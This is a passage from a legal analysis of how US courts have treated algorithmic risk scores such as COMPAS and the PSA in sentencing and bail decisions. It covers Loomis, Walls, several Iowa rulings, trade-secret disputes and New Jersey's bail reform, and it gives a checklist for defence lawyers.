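*State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test* (Murphy, 2017) retells ProPublica's account of one such case, in which Paul Zilly stole a lawnmower and some tools in Barron County, Wisconsin. The prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail, and the defence agreed. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in state prison. When Zilly later challenged the sentence, Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing. Babler cut the term to eighteen months and said this was probably what he would have given without the scores.

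Zilly's sentence was cut by six months because his judge admitted that the score had influenced it. Judge Horne said that the score had made no difference, which an appeal court can hardly test. He may well have been right, since he had the defendant's long criminal record and an alleged shooting to consider. But judges have a reason to believe that their own sentences were sound. The European Court of Human Rights rejected similar reasoning in the ByLock case, where the Turkish courts had said that the missing evidence would not have changed the result.

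### The case for the ruling

The Wisconsin court was comparing COMPAS with what judges did before, which was to guess who would reoffend. Those guesses had no published weights or validation study either. If the court had banned risk scores, judges would still have made predictions, and people with low scores would have lost a useful argument for staying out of prison. The justices could reasonably prefer an imperfect tool with limits on its use.

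Loomis was also a weak test case. The opinion does not mention him calling any answer on the list false. His lawyer conceded at oral argument that there would have been no challenge to the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A case with a visible mistake in the data, or a judge like Babler, would have tested the court's reasoning much more.

This argument supports using scores more than it supports keeping the formula secret. A judge who acts on a hunch normally has to give reasons, and the defendant can answer them. If she thinks he will reoffend because he has no job, he can show her a new employment contract. He can't answer a secret formula's rating of "high" in the same way. A tool can also be useful without being secret. The Public Safety Assessment has published weights, and Freeman notes that Pennsylvania was developing a sentencing tool largely in public. She proposes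 that Wisconsin make access to the source code a condition of its roughly $1.77 million contract with the company. The court could have encouraged this by allowing judges to consider only tools that the defence can inspect.

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court asked the federal government for its opinion, the government advised against taking the case, and the Court declined in June 2017. Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, although judges elsewhere have cited it in disputes about what the defence must be shown.

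### Has Wisconsin tested the tool since?

The court's caution about a national sample was out of date when it ruled. On January 25, 2016, nearly six months earlier, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections had switched to comparison groups drawn only from Wisconsin. The main group contained 76,776 assessments, 60,817 of men and 15,959 of women. The change did not apply to earlier scores, so Loomis's stayed the same.

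This normed the tool's scores but did not validate them. A new comparison group could move someone from decile 8 to decile 7 even if the tool predicted nothing.

A month after the ruling, the department's reentry director told a committee of state legislators that COMPAS had been "validated both internally and externally" (Jackson, 2016, in *Responses to Study Committee's Questions*). She did not name a study, and validation in other states would not meet the court's concern. Wisconsin had previously paid for a local study, the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument* (2009), which examined an older form that the state had last validated in 1984.

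Loudermilk Bhatia's thesis offers some local evidence for COMPAS, though it is not conclusive. People with high COMPAS levels were more likely to return to prison than people with medium or low levels. But officers supervise high-risk people more closely and so have more chances to catch them breaking the rules, which could explain some of the difference even if they behaved no worse. She recommended a rigorous external validation.

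It is unclear whether the Wisconsin Department of Corrections has since completed a study validating COMPAS in the state, and no prominent ruling seems to have revised the court's five cautions. In 2025, the department's website still described COMPAS as informing decisions from arrest to discharge. The justices wanted the cautions updated regularly as new data appeared, so a lawyer who finds the 2016 wording in a client's presentence report has good reason to ask which comparison group the tool used and whether anyone has tested it in Wisconsin.

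## What must the defence be shown, and when must it object?

The clearest win for an American defendant since *Loomis* came in Kansas, after the sentencing judge refused a lawyer's request for the completed risk questionnaire. In Iowa, defendants have mostly lost because their lawyers did not object at sentencing, or objected without offering any evidence. The Iowa Supreme Court therefore seems never to have decided whether an unexplained score violates due process. When a vendor has claimed trade secrecy, courts have ordered disclosure on confidential terms in a parole lawsuit and a murder prosecution, but a defendant at a sentencing hearing has weaker legal means of getting such an order.

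### The Kansas cover sheet

In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals considered a dispute over who would supervise Walls on probation. He had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the state's sentencing guidelines called for probation. Kansas judges could assign someone to a community corrections programme, instead of the court's own officers, only if the LSI-R questionnaire rated the person as at least moderate risk, and it rated Walls as high risk.

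Walls's lawyer found this hard to reconcile with a record of nonviolent misdemeanours and no drug or alcohol problem, and asked for the completed questionnaire. Walls got only the cover page, which gave totals for broad areas. The lawyer then asked for the questions, the answers and the points for each. Kansas law requires judges to share the presentence report and "other diagnostic reports", but the trial judge refused because he thought only a medical provider could produce a diagnostic report.

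The appeal judges disagreed. Under a Kansas Supreme Court rule, an LSI-R completed before sentencing is part of the presentence report, so the defence was entitled to all of it. They also found a due process violation, because the law had required the judge to rely on the rating and Walls had no chance to challenge the information behind it. They vacated the sentence and ordered the trial court to give him the complete assessment before resentencing him. Seven years earlier, in *Malenchik*, Indiana's justices had not required the scoring sheets for the same questionnaire.

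The ruling is unpublished, so lawyers can cite it as persuasive authority, but other Kansas courts don't have to follow it. Its due-process reasoning also depends on a statute that made the rating decisive, so a prosecutor could distinguish a case in which the judge was free to ignore the score.

The order also excludes proprietary material, which Walls hadn't requested. The exclusion matters less for the LSI-R than it would for COMPAS. The LSI-R has 54 items worth one point each, so a lawyer with the item scores can check the total. But the publisher's scoring manual is probably proprietary, and without it the lawyer may struggle to show that an officer was wrong to add a point for a poor attitude to supervision, for example. Under the same order, a defendant scored with COMPAS would see the answers but not the weights, and so would be in roughly the same position as Loomis.

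### How Iowa's question stayed open

A US appeal court will usually not consider a claim unless the defence objected in the trial court. Iowa relaxes this requirement for most mistakes at sentencing, but not for information in a presentence report, where risk scores appear.

The Iowa Supreme Court decided three cases about risk scores on December 14, 2018. In one, Sean Gordon had admitted a sexual offence against a 14-year-old. One tool rated his risk as average and another rated it as high. The judge mentioned both ratings before sentencing him to up to ten years in prison, although the presentence report recommended a suspended sentence. The Court of Appeals voted five to four to order a new sentence, according to the Charles City Press' *Iowa Supreme Court affirms Charles City man's rape sentence*. The majority found no statute that authorised this use of the scores. But Gordon's lawyer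 had not objected to them at sentencing, so the Supreme Court declined to consider his due-process claim and upheld the sentence.

In *State of Iowa v. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (Iowa Supreme Court, 2018), prosecutors had agreed to recommend probation for a burglary. The presentence report had one sentence about the Iowa Risk Revised (IRR), a short statistical tool, which recommended intensive supervision. The judge cited that risk level in rejecting the plea agreement and sent Guise to prison for up to ten years. The defence had corrected one point in the report, saying that Guise's "explosive attitude" appeared only when he was on methamphetamine.

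In *State of Iowa v. Mitch Buesing* (Iowa Supreme Court, 2018), the defence made one correction, to Buesing's weight. His lawyer then told the judge that he knew of no reason not to use the report, which rated Buesing as high risk.

The justices would not decide whether the lawyers' failure to object had violated the right to effective counsel either, because the trial records contained too little about the tools. Guise and Buesing could raise that claim in a separate case after conviction, but someone with a short sentence may be free before such a case ends. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) left Eric Campbell with the same option after his lawyer also failed to object.

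The law professor Douglas Berman wrote that the Iowa Supreme Court "dodges" the due-process question, in a post reproduced in the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing*. The justices could hardly have ruled on the IRR's reliability from the report's one sentence about it. But Guise also argued that a bare conclusion, with no account of the tool's limits, was not accurate information, and they could have considered that argument by reading the sentence.

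A few months later, in *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court decided the part of the issue that needed no evidence. It held that risk scores are "on their face" pertinent information, so Iowa's general sentencing law lets judges consider them. It expressly did not decide whether the tools worked. Evan Headley, whom two tools had rated in their upper categories, had also argued that the judge didn't know the tools' limits. The court said it would need evidence to assess that argument, and his lawyer had told the trial judge that the defence had no corrections.

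### What Martin's objection lacked

Demetrias Martin's lawyer did object, in *State of Iowa v. Martin* (Iowa Supreme Court, 2024). Martin was serving 25 years for robbery, and a change in the law allowed the judge to reduce the minimum he had to serve from 70 per cent of his sentence to as little as 50, a difference of five years. The new law required the judge to consider several factors, including "a validated risk assessment". An addition to Martin's presentence report gave his IRR results, which were "high" for violent reoffending and "moderate/high" for what the report called continuous victimization.

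The lawyer complained that this was only a conclusion. He didn't know the criteria, the questions, the answers or whether anyone had normed the tool to the local population, so he had no way to respond. The judge partly agreed. She said she could weigh the assessment only "minimally" because she didn't know the factors behind it either. She kept the 70 per cent minimum, mainly because of the harm to the victim and the community.

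The Supreme Court upheld the sentence unanimously. It held that a judge may consider a score when the defendant knows about it in advance and "fails to present evidence exposing some actual unsoundness in it". Martin's lawyer had received the report about two months before the hearing. He could have called its author to testify, filed a written denial to go with the report, subpoenaed other witnesses or asked for a postponement, but he did none of these. On appeal Martin also argued that nobody had shown that the IRR was validated, but he hadn't raised this at sentencing, so the justices left that question "for another day".

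It is somewhat circular to require evidence that a tool is unsound from a man who complains that he can't see how it works. The court answered that he had ways of finding out and didn't try them. The main difference from Walls is that Walls's lawyer turned much the same complaint into a request that the judge could grant or refuse, while the Martin opinion mentions no request for the questions and answers.

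His objection probably helped him at the hearing, since the judge discounted the score. It also left him with less to appeal, because it is hard to overturn a decision for using a score that the judge gave little weight.

### Three days' notice

In 2018, Justice Brent Appel agreed that Gordon, Guise and Buesing should lose their appeals because their lawyers had not objected, but he wrote separately, at greatest length in Guise's case. He thought a lawyer in 2017 should have known the standard criticisms of risk tools, which a quick search would have turned up. He also allowed that Guise's lawyer might have chosen not to draw attention to the score, because Guise had a favourable plea agreement and the presentence report mentioned the score only in passing.

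Appel worried mainly about time. Iowa lawyers often see the presentence report only a few days before the hearing, and the statute guarantees them just three. Seriously challenging a tool's reliability requires an expert, a poor defendant needs the court's approval to hire one, and the state will then want its own. All this would delay the hearing for weeks. A jailed defendant who hopes for probation could spend longer locked up by contesting the score than by accepting it.

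He concluded that if the defendant doesn't get an adequate opportunity to challenge the score, the judge should not use it. No other justice joined that opinion. But in 2024 the Iowa Supreme Court relied on Martin's two months of notice, so a lawyer who gets three days' notice, asks for more time and is refused has a much better case than Martin had.

Appel also warned that a risk tool might count arrests that never led to a conviction, which Iowa judges may not use as a basis for a sentence. A judge might then rely on those arrests indirectly without realising it. Nobody in Guise's case knew whether the IRR counted them. Appel did not oppose risk tools altogether, because he thought a judge's intuition could hide bias and that a well-designed tool might check it.

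### Objections that failed in 2025

Later Iowa cases show how exact an objection has to be. In *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025), the tool had marked Allen, who was convicted of robbery, as "unsatisfactory, or unemployed, or unemployable", although he was working in prison as a barber for 58 cents an hour. His lawyer raised the job at sentencing and argued that the rating inflated his score. The Iowa Court of Appeals held that Allen hadn't shown the rating was a mistake, because the tool might have been designed to count only work in the community. The trial judge had heard about the job and had cut his minimum term from 65 to 60 per cent of ten years.

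Allen also lost on two other objections that look stronger. He argued that he had received two points for "two or more current counts" when he faced only one, and four points for a probation revocation about twenty years old. His lawyer had raised neither objection at the hearing, so the appeal judges would not consider them. If Allen was right about the first, his lawyer could have proved the error by showing the court the charging document.

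According to the Iowa Court of Appeals' *State of Iowa v. Joseph Steven Tyler Harris* (2025), Harris's lawyer asked to examine Harris's probation officer, who had neither written the report nor completed the assessment. On appeal, Harris complained that he couldn't question the report's author, but he had not asked to do so. He had not mentioned due process at the hearing either.

A different argument succeeded that month in *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025). The Iowa Court of Appeals vacated Sheets's sentences after he argued that the trial judge hadn't recognised his own discretion over the risk information in the report. Sheets did not need to prove anything about the tool, because his complaint was about the judge's understanding of the law.

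The Iowa Supreme Court agreed to review *State v. Hallock* in October 2025, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch. In that case, the justices repeated that defendants can usually raise procedural errors at sentencing for the first time on appeal, but kept the exception for presentence reports. Hallock's complaint concerned a spoken victim statement. A complaint about a risk score would normally still need an objection at the hearing.

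### Can the vendor refuse?

A defence lawyer who asks for the weights may be told that they are a trade secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. Such a privilege lets the owner withhold the information unless the defendant first shows that he needs it, which is difficult for someone who hasn't seen it. In commercial lawsuits, judges normally order disclosure under a protective order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. Wexler argued that defendants should get at least as much access as business rivals do, especially since defence lawyers don't compete with the software's owner.

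She has also written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole in 2016 after a high COMPAS score. He found that staff had wrongly answered one question about his disciplinary record. He could show the mistake but not how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret. The parole board released him after a later hearing.

Vendors reply that a leak can't be undone, that a company selling to many agencies would have to show its code to a large number of defence experts, and that testing a program is a better way to find out whether it works than reading its code. A California appeals court accepted the trade secret privilege in *People v. Chubbs* (2015) and overturned an order to disclose the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA mixture points to a suspect.

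The argument about testing is the best of these, but it applies only to the version tested. OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used until 2026, had a published model, and staff still scored people with the wrong formula. Leaks are also a risk, but courts manage that risk in patent disputes between direct competitors, who have far more to gain from a leak.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents for TrueAllele, a DNA program, under a protective order. Prosecutors wanted to use the program's results in a murder case against Corey Pickett. The company would let his expert inspect the roughly 170,000 lines of code only under strict conditions, including handwritten notes and a $1 million liability for a breach. The state said reading it all would take about eight and a half years. Errors that outsiders had found in other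 DNA programs influenced the court's decision. The court told judges to consider whether a request for disclosure has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

*Pickett* concerned evidence of guilt, and the defence needed the code for a hearing on whether the software was reliable enough to use at trial. Sentencing has no equivalent hearing. A defence lawyer can still use the same reasoning, because a risk score may also add years to the client's time in prison, but would have to persuade a judge to extend it to sentencing.

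In *Flores v. Stanford*, people serving life sentences in New York for crimes they committed as juveniles sued the parole board in federal court, arguing that it denied them a meaningful chance of release. The board considered COMPAS scores in its parole decisions. In 2021 the court let the plaintiffs share confidential material about the tool's data and models with their expert, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, over the objections of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. The court relied on a protective order to keep the material private. The ruling did not decide whether the board had used the scores lawfully.

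The plaintiffs got this far because a civil lawsuit allows months of document requests, including to companies that aren't parties. Someone awaiting sentence has only days, and usually a public defender with many other clients. The protective order also prevents other prisoners from simply reusing what Rudin saw.

A legislature can remove the trade secrecy obstacle more easily. A 2019 Idaho law entitles a party to the calculations behind a pretrial score and stops the tool's builder from using trade secrecy to block discovery in a criminal case. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it wouldn't have helped Loomis, whose score was used at sentencing.

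### Why evidence rules help so little

American judges screen expert testimony for reliability before a jury hears it. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. It can't take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must send new rules to Congress by May 1 for them to take effect that December 1.

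Even then it would do almost nothing for a defendant contesting a risk score. The federal rules, other than those on privilege, don't apply at sentencing, in bail hearings or when a court revokes probation. State courts have their own rules, which often contain the same exemption. Under that exemption, the defence can't use the reliability test, but a vendor can still claim a privilege where the law recognises one, such as Wisconsin's statutory trade-secret privilege.

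Lawyers can also challenge a score's reliability without relying on the trial rules. Appel suggested that a judge could exclude an unreliable score as irrelevant to the sentence. In federal court, the sentencing guidelines require disputed information to have "sufficient indicia of reliability". This standard is loose, but lawyers can cite it. A defendant can also insist on accurate information under due process, if the defence raises the point in time.

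### What to request and put on the record

The rulings suggest that a defence lawyer who receives a presentence report with a risk score should do the following, preferably in writing and before the hearing:

1. Ask for the completed assessment, with every question, answer and item score. If the court supplies only totals, name what is missing and get a ruling, as Walls's lawyer did.
2. Ask separately for the scoring manual, weights, cut-offs and comparison group, and offer to accept a protective order. Walls didn't ask for proprietary material, and the court left it out.
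3. Find out who completed the assessment and subpoena that person. Harris's lawyer asked for the wrong one.
4. Deny each wrong entry in writing and attach proof, including proof of how the tool should treat it. For Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant whose missed hearing happened while he was in jail, that means the jail's log and the page of the manual on people in custody. Allen had only the first half of this.
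5. If there isn't enough time, ask for a postponement and an expert, and explain what the expert would examine. Ask the judge to disregard the score if she refuses. The client should decide whether this is worth any extra time in custody.
6. State each ground separately, including due process, lack of validation, lack of local norming and any use of arrests without conviction. Martin lost his validation argument because his lawyer had raised only the lack of information.
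7. Ask the judge to acknowledge that she need not give the score any weight, and to state how much weight she gave it.

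## How have courts treated risk scores in bail decisions?

American courts have let judges consider risk scores in bail decisions, and no prominent ruling has struck down a pretrial tool. The most developed case law comes from New Jersey, which rebuilt its bail system around the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2017. Judges there may rely heavily on the PSA's recommendation, but prosecutors must still prove that detention is necessary. The defence receives the assessment before the hearing but has only a few days to find a mistake in it.

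At a bail hearing, unlike at sentencing, the law still presumes the defendant innocent, so the judge can't use jail as a punishment. Bail hearings in many US courts last only a few minutes, and the defence has little time to prepare.

### When can the government jail someone before trial?

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984, which lets judges detain people before trial because they are dangerous. A judge had detained Anthony Salerno under the Act after prosecutors described him as the boss of the Genovese crime family and offered witnesses who would link him to two murder conspiracies. The majority regarded this kind of detention as regulation, not punishment, because Congress wanted to prevent crime, confined detention to serious charges and limited how long it could last.

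The ruling relied heavily on the hearing that the Act requires. Prosecutors must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably protect other people. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the proof needed for a conviction. Defendants can have a lawyer, testify, present witnesses and cross-examine the government's. A judge who orders detention must give written reasons, and a higher court can review the decision quickly.

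Salerno's case did not involve a risk score, but lawyers on both sides can use the ruling. Prosecutors can cite the justices' view that predicting future crime is not inherently impossible. Defence lawyers can reply that the Court approved detention for someone who presents "an identified and articulable threat", and that a risk band does not identify a particular threat. A band also estimates what people do after release, whereas the judge has to decide whether any release conditions would prevent that conduct. Even a very high score would therefore rarely meet the standard on its own.

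In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime and ordering all of them to stay home at night. He thought the majority's reasoning would allow this. The majority's best reply is that the government must prove something about the individual at a hearing. That reply would fail if a judge detained someone because of a score alone, especially if the tool counted unemployment against people, as some do.

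### How New Jersey decides

New Jersey used to rely on money bail. One in eight people in its county jails was there because they couldn't pay $2,500 or less, according to a 2013 study quoted in *State v. Habeeb Robinson* (2017), the state Supreme Court's first ruling on its bail reform. Richer defendants could buy their release even if they were dangerous. In 2014 voters approved a constitutional amendment that let judges detain people without bail, and the new system started on January 1, 2017.

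When police charge someone by warrant, a pretrial officer prepares the PSA. The state's Decision Making Framework then combines the scores with the charge to recommend either a level of monitoring or no release. The lowest level is a monthly phone call, and the highest includes electronic monitoring or home detention. A judge must decide on release within 48 hours of the person's arrival in jail and choose the least restrictive conditions that would work. Judges can set money bail only to make sure someone attends court, and only if milder measures would not be enough.

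A judge can't order detention unless the prosecutor asks for it. If the prosecutor does, the defendant stays in jail until a detention hearing, usually within three working days. Unless a grand jury has already indicted the defendant, the prosecutor must show a well-grounded suspicion that they committed the offence. The prosecutor must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that no release conditions would reasonably prevent flight, danger to others or interference with the case. The law presumes release unless the charge is murder or carries a possible life sentence. In those cases it presumes detention, but the defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

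In 2017, prosecutors sought detention in 19,366 of 44,319 warrant cases. Judges held 14,016 hearings and refused detention in about 43 per cent of them. The hearings were clearly more than a formality, but these figures don't show how often judges departed from the recommendation.

### What the defence must receive

Prosecutors charged Habeeb Robinson with murder. He scored 3 out of 6 on the PSA for risk of missing court and 4 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, with a flag for violence. Prosecutors gave his lawyer the PSA and summaries of the evidence, but not the eyewitnesses' statements or the surveillance video.

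The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in every detention case. They must also provide all evidence that favours the defendant, along with statements and reports, including those held by the police, that relate to the suspicion of guilt or to any risk they raise at the hearing. They don't have to hand over video at this stage. The court gave the example of a judge who had ordered footage from 25 body cameras, which neither side could have reviewed in a few days. Justice Barry Albin objected that prosecutors could now withhold a recording of the alleged crime and supply a written summary instead.

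These rules are fairly generous to defendants who contest a score. If prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to detain Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant, his lawyer would receive the PSA, which would count the missed hearing, and could look up the published weights. The jail's log would be harder to get. His lawyer could argue that the prosecutor must produce it because it favours the defendant, but the prosecutor would have no reason to look for it unless the lawyer asked.

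The lawyer could also ask to postpone the hearing for up to five days to find the log, but Mr Pruitt would spend those days in jail. The law lets a judge reopen the hearing later if new information has a material bearing on release. A prosecutor might object that the log is not new information, because Mr Pruitt knew all along where he had been that day, even though he had no proof.

### How much weight the recommendation can carry

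In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered two defendants whom the system had recommended against releasing, for different reasons.

Hassan Travis was 23, with a job and no criminal record. The PSA gave him 1 out of 6 on both scales, the lowest possible score. The Decision Making Framework still recommended against release because he was charged with first-degree robbery. It made the same recommendation for anyone charged with that offence, or with escape, carjacking, sexual assault or several other offences. A court rule let judges treat such a recommendation as enough evidence to justify detention. The trial judge cited the recommendation, the violence of the robbery and the evidence against Travis in keeping him in jail.

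The justices rewrote the rule because the legislature had created a presumption of detention only for murder and offences carrying a life sentence. Under the new rule, a recommendation based on any other charge could not justify detention by itself. Anyone detained solely on such a recommendation could ask for a new hearing. Travis had by then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and been released to await sentence, so the court did not decide whether his judge had been wrong.

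Judges must still consider the recommendation, and they "may rely heavily on it" as part of their overall analysis. Prosecutors wanted to keep the old rule for recommendations based on high scores. The court refused because a single rule would be easier to apply, but it did not decide whether a high score could ever be enough.

A judge who departs from a recommendation must explain why. Justice Albin pointed out that this applies even when the judge is following the legislature's presumption of release, and he hoped the court would revise the framework. Judges must also give written reasons for detaining someone, so the burden of explanation doesn't fall entirely on decisions to release.

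Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a shooting and, separately, over 349 bags of heroin. In the drug case, he scored 5 for risk of missing court and 6 for risk of a new arrest, partly because staff had counted the shooting as a pending charge. But police had arrested him for both on the same day, so he had not been on release for the shooting when he allegedly committed the drug offence. The trial judge "look[ed] behind the numbers" and noted that without the pending charge the recommendation would have been to release him. The justices agreed that the entry was wrong and suggested that the error may have come from a complaint that gave his arrest date as August 8 instead of August 4.

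The judge noticed the false entry, apparently without having the official definition of a pending charge in front of him. The defendant's lawyer had helped by complaining that the score was "almost like double-dipping". The lawyer's reason was wrong, since the definition doesn't depend on whether the defendant knew about the charge, but the complaint drew attention to the right entry. Field studies of bail judges have not tested whether they notice false entries.

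Despite the correction, the justices sent Mercedes's case back for a new decision and kept him in custody in the meantime. They thought the trial judge had given too little weight to nine missed hearings and had been wrong to treat two drug convictions as one. The PSA counts only one non-violent conviction of that kind, but a judge can consider both. Someone who proves that a score is wrong may therefore still lose because of the record behind it.

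### Two federal lawsuits

Brittan Holland and an insurance company that backed bail bonds challenged the New Jersey reform as a whole. Police had arrested Holland over a bar fight, and the recommendation was to detain him, partly because the PSA had flagged him for violence. Holland gave up his detention hearing and accepted home detention with an electronic monitor, and in return the prosecutor withdrew the request to jail him. He then argued that the US Constitution entitled him to pay money bail instead.

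In *Holland v. Rosen* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected the claim that defendants have a fundamental right to cash bail or commercial bonds. It found that these became common in the United States only from the middle to late nineteenth century, too recently to support such a right. It also noted that money bail had kept poor defendants in jail. The court held that New Jersey could reasonably prefer other conditions, and that the detention hearing adequately protected defendants.

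The ruling did not address whether the PSA was accurate or how Holland's flag had arisen, because he hadn't disputed that he was potentially dangerous. His case shows that a score can affect a case before a judge considers it. A recommendation against release gives the prosecutor more leverage in negotiations, and a defendant who reaches an agreement has no ruling on the score to appeal.

June Rodgers alleged in a lawsuit that a man had murdered her son days after a New Jersey court released him. She blamed the PSA and sued the foundation responsible for it under the state's product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products.

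The Third Circuit's *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) upheld the dismissal of Rodgers's claim because the PSA was not a "product". The foundation did not distribute it commercially, and a formula for estimating risk was not a physical object or similar to one. The judges added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise free-speech concerns. The decision isn't binding precedent, but the same reasoning would make a similar claim harder for a defendant kept in jail because of a faulty score. A company that sells its tool, like the one behind COMPAS, couldn't argue that it doesn't distribute the tool commercially, but it could still argue that a formula isn't like a physical object.

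### Idaho, California and other states

Idaho was the first state to pass a law requiring transparency in pretrial risk assessment tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). An early version would have stopped courts from using a tool until someone had shown it was free of bias against protected groups. Legislators dropped that condition, but *State Laws on RATs*, on the campaign website Mapping Pretrial Injustice, still lists it. A lawyer who relies on that summary could cite a rule that doesn't exist.

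Idaho's enacted statute, *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, makes public all the data and records used to build or validate a tool, and lets anyone audit and test it. It bars the use of trade secrecy to block disclosure in both civil and criminal cases. Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores when a court "has considered" the tool. Read literally, this may give them access too late for the first bail hearing, although they could use the information to ask for a new decision.

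The Idaho Supreme Court later issued *In re* (2024), an order that took effect on January 1, 2025 and allows courts to consider only approved pretrial tools. The court described the PSA and a Virginia tool as "validated nationally", but national validation doesn't establish that either works well in Idaho.

In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment across the state. Most people rated low risk would have gone home without paying, while those rated high risk would have waited in jail for a judge. The bail industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law in November 2020. It is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of risk scores, because opponents included both bail companies that wanted to keep cash bail and civil-rights groups, such as Human Rights Watch, that objected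 to the tools. Counties can still use the tools.

No state seems to have banned pretrial scores outright, but several restrict them.

| State | Position on pretrial scores | What a defendant can use |
|---|---|---|
| California | No statewide system, but counties may use tools | Agencies must validate their tools and publish information about them |
| Idaho | Courts may consider only approved tools | Access to the calculation and to the records behind the tool |
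| Illinois | Allowed, in a state that abolished cash bail in 2023 | A score can't be the only reason for detention, and the defence gets the scoring system and may challenge its validity |
| New Jersey | Part of every warrant case | The defence receives the PSA, and the charge-based recommendation can't justify detention alone, with two exceptions |
| New York | Allowed under conditions | The defence can obtain the tool on request, and it must be validated and free of discrimination |
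| Texas | The state's bail report must not contain a score or recommendation | The judge sees a summary of the person's criminal record |

Illinois probably gives defendants the most useful right, because its law expressly lets them challenge the tool's validity as well as the data in it. Texas leaves the prediction to the judge, which avoids arguments about a tool's weights, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the factors.

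### The argument over using scores at all

Supporters argue that scores are consistent, because two people with the same record get the same result, and that they offer an alternative to cash bail. Their best example is New Jersey, where judges ordered only 44 people in warrant cases to post money bail in 2017, and the pretrial jail population fell by 20 per cent. But the state had also changed its bail law, created a monitoring service and set deadlines for trials, so these results can't be attributed to the PSA alone. *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) found no evidence that such tools make the public less safe, but concluded that it was unclear whether they usually lead to large, lasting cuts in jailing.

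Courts can also limit cash bail without using risk scores. Under a 2019 settlement, Harris County, Texas, releases most people accused of misdemeanours without payment, and a federal judge refused to end the settlement in October 2026 (Nguyen, 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). But Texas laws of 2021 and 2025 and an executive order by President Trump have pushed towards more cash bail. Scores compare best with a system that jails people for being poor, and that comparison will become more relevant again if cash bail returns.

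The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US organisation that had long promoted risk assessment, changed its position in February 2020. In *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), it said a year of study had convinced it that pretrial justice required racial justice. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), it argued that the tools repeat the racism in their data, can't accurately predict flight or violent crime, and label people "risky" even when they will probably succeed on release. Public defenders' groups had also grown more cautious. Several had endorsed validated tools in 2017, but *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) raised concerns that the tools fail to address existing racial bias.

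Researchers answered the institute in an open letter, which Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) developed into *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They defended the tools against claims of poor accuracy, racial bias and higher detention rates, but also recommended improvements. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a review by NAPSA, the US association of pretrial agencies, reported that most studies found no bias, though NAPSA's members run such tools and so have an interest in that finding.

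The institute is right that a "high" label can mislead, but a court could fix that by reporting how many people with that label miss court. The problem it raises with the data is harder to fix. Removing the tool would not remove the bias, though, because judges who decide without a score also see arrest records.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* proposes that a tool should never recommend detention, only a hearing with strong safeguards. This fits the case law better than abolishing such tools. Travis's case supports the proposal because his scores were the lowest possible, and the recommendation against release only repeated the charge, which the judge already knew.

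### India: no probability scores for bail?

The question has also come up in India, where roughly three-quarters of prisoners are awaiting trial. In 2023 a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court, while refusing a man bail, asked ChatGPT about the general approach to bail in cases of cruelty. The judge stressed that the answer had no bearing on the merits of the case. In 2025 the Kerala High Court barred judges in its lower courts from using AI to reach findings or decisions.

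Jha's *Bail can't be based on probability scores* reports that former Chief Justice of India D. Y. Chandrachud proposed five tests for AI in courts on November 28, 2026. Under these tests, humans should keep control of judicial decisions, and courts should not use AI-based probability scores in matters of personal liberty. Courts should also tell people whenever AI is used in their cases, make sure the technology reaches those without digital access, and protect sensitive data. He would exclude any tool that failed even one test. Because he proposed the tests in a speech to a legal technology conference, they are not legally binding.

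Taken literally, his second test would be stricter than New Jersey's rules or the EU's AI Act, because it would exclude even a score that a judge only consults. It might still allow a table of points that staff add up by hand, since that isn't obviously AI. It would also exclude scores that help people get released. Indian judges already decide bail without such scores, so a ban would not help the prisoners those judges have declined to release.

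## Can a defendant argue that a score is unreliable for people like them?

Defendants and prisoners can argue this, and the clearest success came in Canada in 2018. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, persuaded the Supreme Court that the prison service had broken the law by using tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. He won under a statute that makes the service responsible for accurate information, but his constitutional claim failed because he had not proved that the tools had actually treated him unfairly. Defendants have a harder task in the United States, where the main dispute concerns race and COMPAS. The US Constitution rarely forbids unequal results unless someone intended them, and the same tool can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another.

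### Ewert's complaint

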